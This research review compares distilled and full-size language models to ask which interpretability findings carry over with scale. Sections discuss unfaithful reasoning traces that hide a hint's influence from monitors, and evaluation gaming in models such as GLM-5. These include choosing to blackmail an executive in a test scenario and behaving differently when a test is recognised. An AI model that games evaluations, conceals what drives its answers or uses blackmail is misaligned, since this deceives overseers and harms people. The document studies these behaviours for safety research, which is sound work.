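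In the position paper *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, Wang (2026) argues that researchers should by default look for reasoning in a model's hidden states and treat the text as only a partial view of them. Wang cites experiments in which meaningless filler tokens kept much of the benefit of a trace on some tasks, but accepts that the text can carry the reasoning when a task forces the model to write out its intermediate steps. The latent and text-based views overlap more than the title suggests, because in a standard transformer the weights and the tokens so far determine every hidden state. The trace therefore does carry information from one forward pass to the next, and the dispute is over whether the model uses a sentence the way a person would read it.

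A trace can also be necessary and mostly sensible but leave out a cause of the answer. Macar and colleagues gave a distilled R1 model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, such as a professor's opinion. They selected 40 traces that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, then gave the model the first part of each trace with the same question but without the hint. The more of the trace they included, the more often the model chose the hinted answer, usually with no jump at any one sentence. Across all traces, the word "Wait" was 30% less common when the model had seen a hint.

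In "nudged reasoning", a hint influences many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to double-check, and the model actually reasons its way to the biased answer. A monitor looking for a false statement might find none. To detect the influence, researchers have to compare many traces with and without the hint, so they must already suspect the hint.

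## Do findings from small or distilled models hold for the full-size ones?

Bogdan and colleagues measured the importance of sentences in a distilled model with 14 billion parameters, and Galichin and colleagues searched for reasoning features in one with 8 billion. Whether their results can be treated as findings about R1, which has 671 billion, depends on how the small models differ from it and on exactly what the researchers claim.

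### What the distilled models share with R1

DeepSeek made its six distilled models by fine-tuning existing Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 samples, the same set it used in the third stage of R1's training. It trained them to predict each next token in these samples and did not follow this with reinforcement learning.

| Model | Starting point | Layers | Entries per activation |
|---|---|---|---|
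| R1 | DeepSeek-V3-Base | 61 | 7,168 |
| Distilled, 1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28 | 1,536 |
| Distilled, 7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 28 | 3,584 |
| Distilled, 8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 4,096 |
| Distilled, 14B | Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 5,120 |
| Distilled, 32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 64 | 5,120 |
| Distilled, 70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 80 | 8,192 |

The six distilled R1 models are all dense, so they can't be used to study routing. The 70B version has fewer total parameters than R1 but does about twice as much computation per token, because R1 has only 37 billion active parameters.

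The training samples contain only R1's text, not its activations, the experts that ran, or the probabilities of other tokens. A distilled model can therefore learn to write the same words for a different reason. Suppose R1 writes "Wait" when a result conflicts with an earlier one, while the distilled model has learned that "Wait" often follows a long calculation. A probe that predicts "Wait" would work in both models. A researcher could distinguish the two causes by inserting an error into some calculations and checking whether "Wait" becomes more likely only after the calculations with errors.

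### Size, architecture and training

R1 and its 8B version differ in size, architecture and training. If a finding from one does not hold in the other, any of these differences could be the cause. Other pairs of models isolate the differences better.

To test the effect of size, researchers can compare models from one family that a developer trained in much the same way. To test the effect of training, they can compare V3-Base with R1, which have the same architecture. They can also follow one model through its training, which takes less compute. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) does this with the open Olmo3 models, using checkpoints from the base model to the reasoning version.

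The effect of architecture is the hardest to isolate because an MoE model has two sizes, its total and active parameter counts. A model with 7 billion total and 1 billion active parameters could be compared with a dense model of either size. The safest design compares it with both and trains all three models on the same data. If the MoE model's result falls between those of the two dense models, its size may explain the result. If it falls outside that range, architecture is a more likely cause. Herbst and colleagues compared OLMoE only with a dense model of the larger size, OLMo, and the two models were trained on different data.

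Direct comparisons of a distilled model's internals with its teacher's are rare. Boppana and colleagues come closest. Their probes predicted the answer early in R1's traces but only later in those of smaller distilled models. A fuller comparison is difficult because the models' activation vectors have different numbers of dimensions and the models split text into tokens differently. To get around both problems, a researcher could give the models the same trace, average each model's activations over each sentence, and compare which pairs of sentences each model represents as similar. Any two capable models will represent the same text somewhat alike, so the comparison would need a baseline, such as the original Llama 3.1 8B's similarity to R1. Only similarity beyond that baseline would suggest that distillation had passed on some of R1's internal organisation.

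### Planning that grows with scale

Some mechanisms are too weak in small models for researchers to notice. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen looked for cases where a model represents a later word before writing it and picks the words in between to fit. They tested dense Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on unfinished sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The expected continuation is "an accountant", so a model that chooses "an" over "a" because "accountant" comes next must already represent that noun.

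All five models were right more than 80% of the time when the answer was "a", the more common article. Only the 14B model exceeded 80% for "an", and the two smallest always chose "a". In a similar test on verbs, models smaller than 14B could work out that one dog was left but still wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog".

The researchers then built attribution graphs and found features that represented the planned word. When they set these features to zero, models that had correctly chosen "an" became less likely to choose it. When they multiplied the features by five in examples a model had got wrong, "an" became much more likely. This worked in the 4B and 8B models too. Multiplying random features did not help.

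The 4B and 8B models already have an early form of the mechanism, so it does not appear suddenly at 14 billion parameters. These two models have far fewer planning features active when they fail than when they succeed, while the 14B model has many active in both cases. Someone studying the 4B model would find the right kind of feature but underestimate how reliably larger models use it, and someone studying the 0.6B model would probably miss it.

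The results on rhyme give more reason for caution. Earlier work at Anthropic found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", it used a "rabbit" feature to choose both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. Hanna and Ameisen tested whether Qwen3 does the same. At the end of the first line, they suppressed the features for one rhyme and amplified those for another. The 8B and 14B models switched to the new rhyme in roughly 40% of cases, but the words before it suited the new ending no better than the original words did. The models therefore kept track of the rhyme without using it to choose the words leading up to it.

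Someone who had studied only these Qwen3 models might have concluded that language models don't plan lines of verse, but Haiku does. Haiku also differs from Qwen3 in its training and perhaps its architecture, so the contrast doesn't prove that size is the reason. Within Qwen3, there were signs of a trend with size. When the researchers steered models towards a word in ordinary prose, the larger ones more often produced a whole phrase leading up to it, such as "in the night".

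### Evaluation gaming in GLM-5

Evaluation awareness means that a model can tell a test from real use. Evaluation gaming means that it also behaves differently because of this. In 2026, Read and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute identified evaluation gaming in GLM-5 and evaluation awareness in Kimi K2.5, but did not find the same phenomenon in smaller models. In one test scenario, an AI agent can blackmail an executive. Kimi K2.5 wrote in roughly 25% of its responses that it might be in a test, but it was about as likely to choose blackmail in those responses as in the others, which shows awareness without evidence of gaming.

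Small stand-ins would have missed the blackmail altogether, but size may not be the cause, since the smaller models were also trained differently. *Blackmail at 8 Billion Parameters* reports tests of seven models of 8 to 72 billion parameters in the same kind of scenario. Larger models generally chose blackmail more often, but Gemma 3 12B chose it in 28% of runs and Llama 3.1 70B in only 3%, and three models never chose it. Adding a few lines to the system prompt that allowed the use of personal information raised the rate of another small model, so a rate of zero can depend on the prompt as well as the model.

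Results for the largest open models don't follow size either. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports how often models recognised a test and adjusted their responses, as measured by Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore. Kimi K2.6 scored 60%, GLM-5.1 scored 39% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 17%, although V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, more than twice as many as GLM-5. The laboratory attributes V4-Pro's low score to weaker reasoning. South China Morning Post's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026) reports that test awareness in Chinese models had risen from near zero in a few months. Such a fast change suggests that training matters a great deal.

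The wording of the test also affects the result. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* surveyed open-weight models on similar scenarios and found that most almost never mentioned being in a test. Even capable models showed no awareness once the prompt stopped telling them to reflect on their own thinking. Researchers should therefore try several prompts before concluding that small models lack a behaviour.

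### Unrelated steering vectors also change behaviour

Researchers can test whether awareness changes behaviour by trying to suppress the awareness with steering. The institute's team did this with GLM-5, following a method from Anthropic. They built a steering vector from texts about evaluation and texts about real use, and applied it at every layer during the blackmail scenario. They also checked that GLM-5 could still do mathematics and call software tools.

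As a control, the UK AISI team made steering vectors for GLM-5 from sentences unrelated to testing. One pair of sentences differed only in whether a woman put a book on the top or the bottom shelf. According to an AI-generated news article, Smith's *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, the book vector changed the rate of blackmail about as much as a vector designed to suppress awareness of being tested. Steering towards the bottom shelf typically led to blackmail, while steering towards the top shelf led to no blackmail and many remarks about being in a test. The effects did not always grow steadily with steering strength.

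If a vector about bookshelves can have this effect, a change in blackmail after steering against awareness of being tested doesn't show that the awareness caused it. Smith reports that the team still thinks Anthropic's experiments probably reveal real gaming, but wants more work done before anyone relies on them. The team also had some early success with vectors meant to change what the model thinks the test is for, rather than whether it thinks it is being tested.

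Anthropic's own controls looked cleaner. One of its system cards, quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, describes the effects of random controls as substantially smaller than those of the main vector. The type of control could explain part of why the results differ. In a space of 7,168 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.012 with any given direction. A vector made from two real sentences lies among directions that the model uses for language, so it may disturb more of the computation. The models themselves may also differ.

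Steering along a random direction can also change a model's output. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered an OLMo model, much smaller than GLM-5, towards or away from social events. At one strength, a random direction lowered the measured rate by 6.6 percentage points compared with no steering. Compared with that random direction, the chosen direction raised the rate by 23.7 points and its reverse lowered it by 17.8. The chosen direction therefore looks stronger than its reverse when the baseline is random steering, but weaker when the baseline is no steering, where the effects are about +17 and −24 points.

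Researchers can't tell from a single control how much steering in general changes behaviour. A better design would use many unrelated vectors of the same length, made from real sentences. If the vector used to steer against awareness had a larger effect than each of 19 such controls, the probability of this happening by chance would be 1 in 20. Researchers could develop this procedure on a small model, but they would have to measure the spread of the controls' effects again on GLM-5.

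### A power law for evaluation awareness

If awareness grew predictably with size, researchers could study it in small models and extrapolate. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues made this case in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025), which reports a power law across 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. Their method has four steps:

1. Run 203 pairs of prompts through a model. The prompts in a pair contrast testing with real use.
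2. At each layer, subtract the average activation for real use from the average for testing. This gives a direction.
3. Score 400 new prompts by how far their activations point along that direction, averaged over tokens.
4. Calculate how well the scores separate test prompts from the rest (AUC, where 0.5 is chance), and keep the best layer.

The researchers then plot the distance between this AUC and 0.5 against model size. A power law has the form

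distance = c · Nᵇ

where N is the number of parameters. Making a model ten times larger multiplies the distance by 10ᵇ. The paper gives no value for b, which makes the forecast hard to use. Suppose a 70-billion-parameter model has an AUC of 0.8, a distance of 0.3. If b is 0.1, a model ten times larger would have a distance of 0.38. If b is 0.3, the distance would be 0.60, which is impossible because the maximum is 0.5. The curve has to flatten somewhere, and data from small models can't show where.

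Extrapolating to GLM-5 also requires deciding which parameters to count. *GLM-5* lists 744 billion total parameters, more than ten times as many as the largest model in the study, but only 40 billion active ones, which is within the study's range. Chaudhary and colleagues acknowledge that MoE models make consistent trends hard to establish. They plot the one MoE model they name, gpt-oss-20b, by its total parameter count. Its result also depended heavily on the chat format they used.

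The trend is based on few models. Apart from the Qwen family, the text names only ten, and only one of these, Llama 3.1 70B, has more than 27 billion parameters. The researchers left Qwen out of the main analysis because of unusual patterns and suspected contamination with test data. An appendix shows that the Qwen models did not follow the trend.

Later work has not upheld it. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) applied nearly the same method to 11 models, with more sizes per family. Depth in the table is the position of the best layer, from 0 at the start of the model to 1 at the end. The last column shows each model's score when asked directly whether a prompt came from a test, where guessing would score 50%.

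| Model | AUC at best layer | Depth of best layer | Accuracy when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.711 | 0.33 | 56.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.791 | 0.96 | 49.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.792 | 0.97 | 47.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.690 | 0.56 | 59.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.754 | 0.02 | 61.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.730 | 0.03 | 58.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 0.89 | 77.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.660 | 0.98 | 61.0% |
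| Gemma 2 27B | 0.586 | 0.30 | 50.7% |

As model size increases, Qwen's scores rise and fall, while Gemma's fall. With 400 prompts, the standard error of each AUC is about 0.025, so chance is unlikely to explain Gemma's drop of 0.17. Llama 3.2 1B, one of the smallest models, had the highest AUC, 0.873. Two checks found no sign that Qwen had memorised the test prompts, which weakens the reason for excluding that family. The trend does not hold for every model family, but it could still hold for Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1, the models in the earlier study's main analysis, which Manek did not retest.

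The depths at which the probes work best raise a doubt about both studies. The best layer for Qwen 14B is the first of 48, and Manek recorded activations before each layer's attention, so each token's vector at that point depends only on the token itself. Averaged over a prompt, the probe's score can reflect only which words the prompt contains. This weakens Manek's suggestion that larger models may represent the distinction more abstractly, in a form available from early layers. Other models in either study may have the same problem, and a trend in such scores would be weak evidence about whether models recognise tests.

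Activations do separate test prompts from others to some degree at most model sizes. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports an AUC above 0.7 at the best layer in all six models it tested, which have up to 49 billion parameters. Small models can therefore show that the separation exists, but their results haven't reliably predicted how strong it will be in GLM-5 or how it will affect GLM-5's behavior.

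### What small models do well

An advantage of small models is that researchers can afford to retrain them, and so can build one where they already know the right answer. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* describes a model trained to use type hints, a feature of the Python programming language, during evaluation but not in real use. Because the researchers had trained in this difference, they could check whether steering made the model behave as it would in real use, and it did. Researchers studying GLM-5 have no such known difference to check their results against.

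Mechanisms found in small models sometimes also appear in larger ones. Hanna and Ameisen cite earlier work in which attribution graphs for multi-step questions looked similar in Gemma 2 2B and the much larger Claude. Olson and colleagues found a link between word meaning and routing in MoE models ranging from small ones to the full R1.

Small models are also useful for finding faults in methods. If a probe on a small model can succeed by detecting vocabulary, or adding an irrelevant vector can change the model's behaviour, researchers should check for the same fault in full-size models.

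### Which claims need the full-size model

These cases suggest a rule based on the kind of claim.

| Claim | Where to test it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A method can give a misleading result | A small model is enough | A random steering direction changes the output |
| A mechanism can exist in a transformer | A small model is enough | A feature for a later word affects the choice of "an" |
| A large model uses the same mechanism | Small model, then one check at full size | The steps in answering a multi-step question |
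| A probe or steering method also works on a large model | Small model, then one check at full size | Predicting the final answer from a trace |
| A large model lacks a mechanism or behaviour | Full size only | Preparing a line of verse for its rhyme |
| How often, how strongly or at which layer something happens | Full size only | The rate of evaluation gaming |
| What a particular expert or router does | The model in question only | The effect of removing one of R1's experts |

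Researchers can check a small-model finding at full size without repeating the whole study. They can write down a prediction from the small model, choose the prompts and the measure in advance, and test only that prediction. For residual-stream probes, this takes little computing time, as the vLLM-Lens developers' test on Kimi K2.5 showed. Training new probes and choosing a layer would add to that time, but both steps are needed because neither the probe direction nor the best layer carries over from a smaller model.

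The first step of the "an accountant" test on R1 would need only the model's next-token probabilities. If R1 correctly predicts "an", a researcher could train a probe for the planned noun and steer along the probe's direction, using unrelated vectors as controls. Success would support the claim that R1 also represents the noun in advance, and the test wouldn't require transcoders for all of R1's layers.

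If a finding from the 8B distilled model fails this check, testing other models can help explain why. The 70B distilled model is also dense and had the same kind of training, so if the finding fails there too, size is the most likely reason. If it holds there, the researcher can test V3-Base, which has R1's size and architecture but not its reasoning training. If the finding holds in V3-Base, that would suggest it fails in R1 because of R1's later training. If it fails in V3-Base too, architecture and total size both remain possible reasons.
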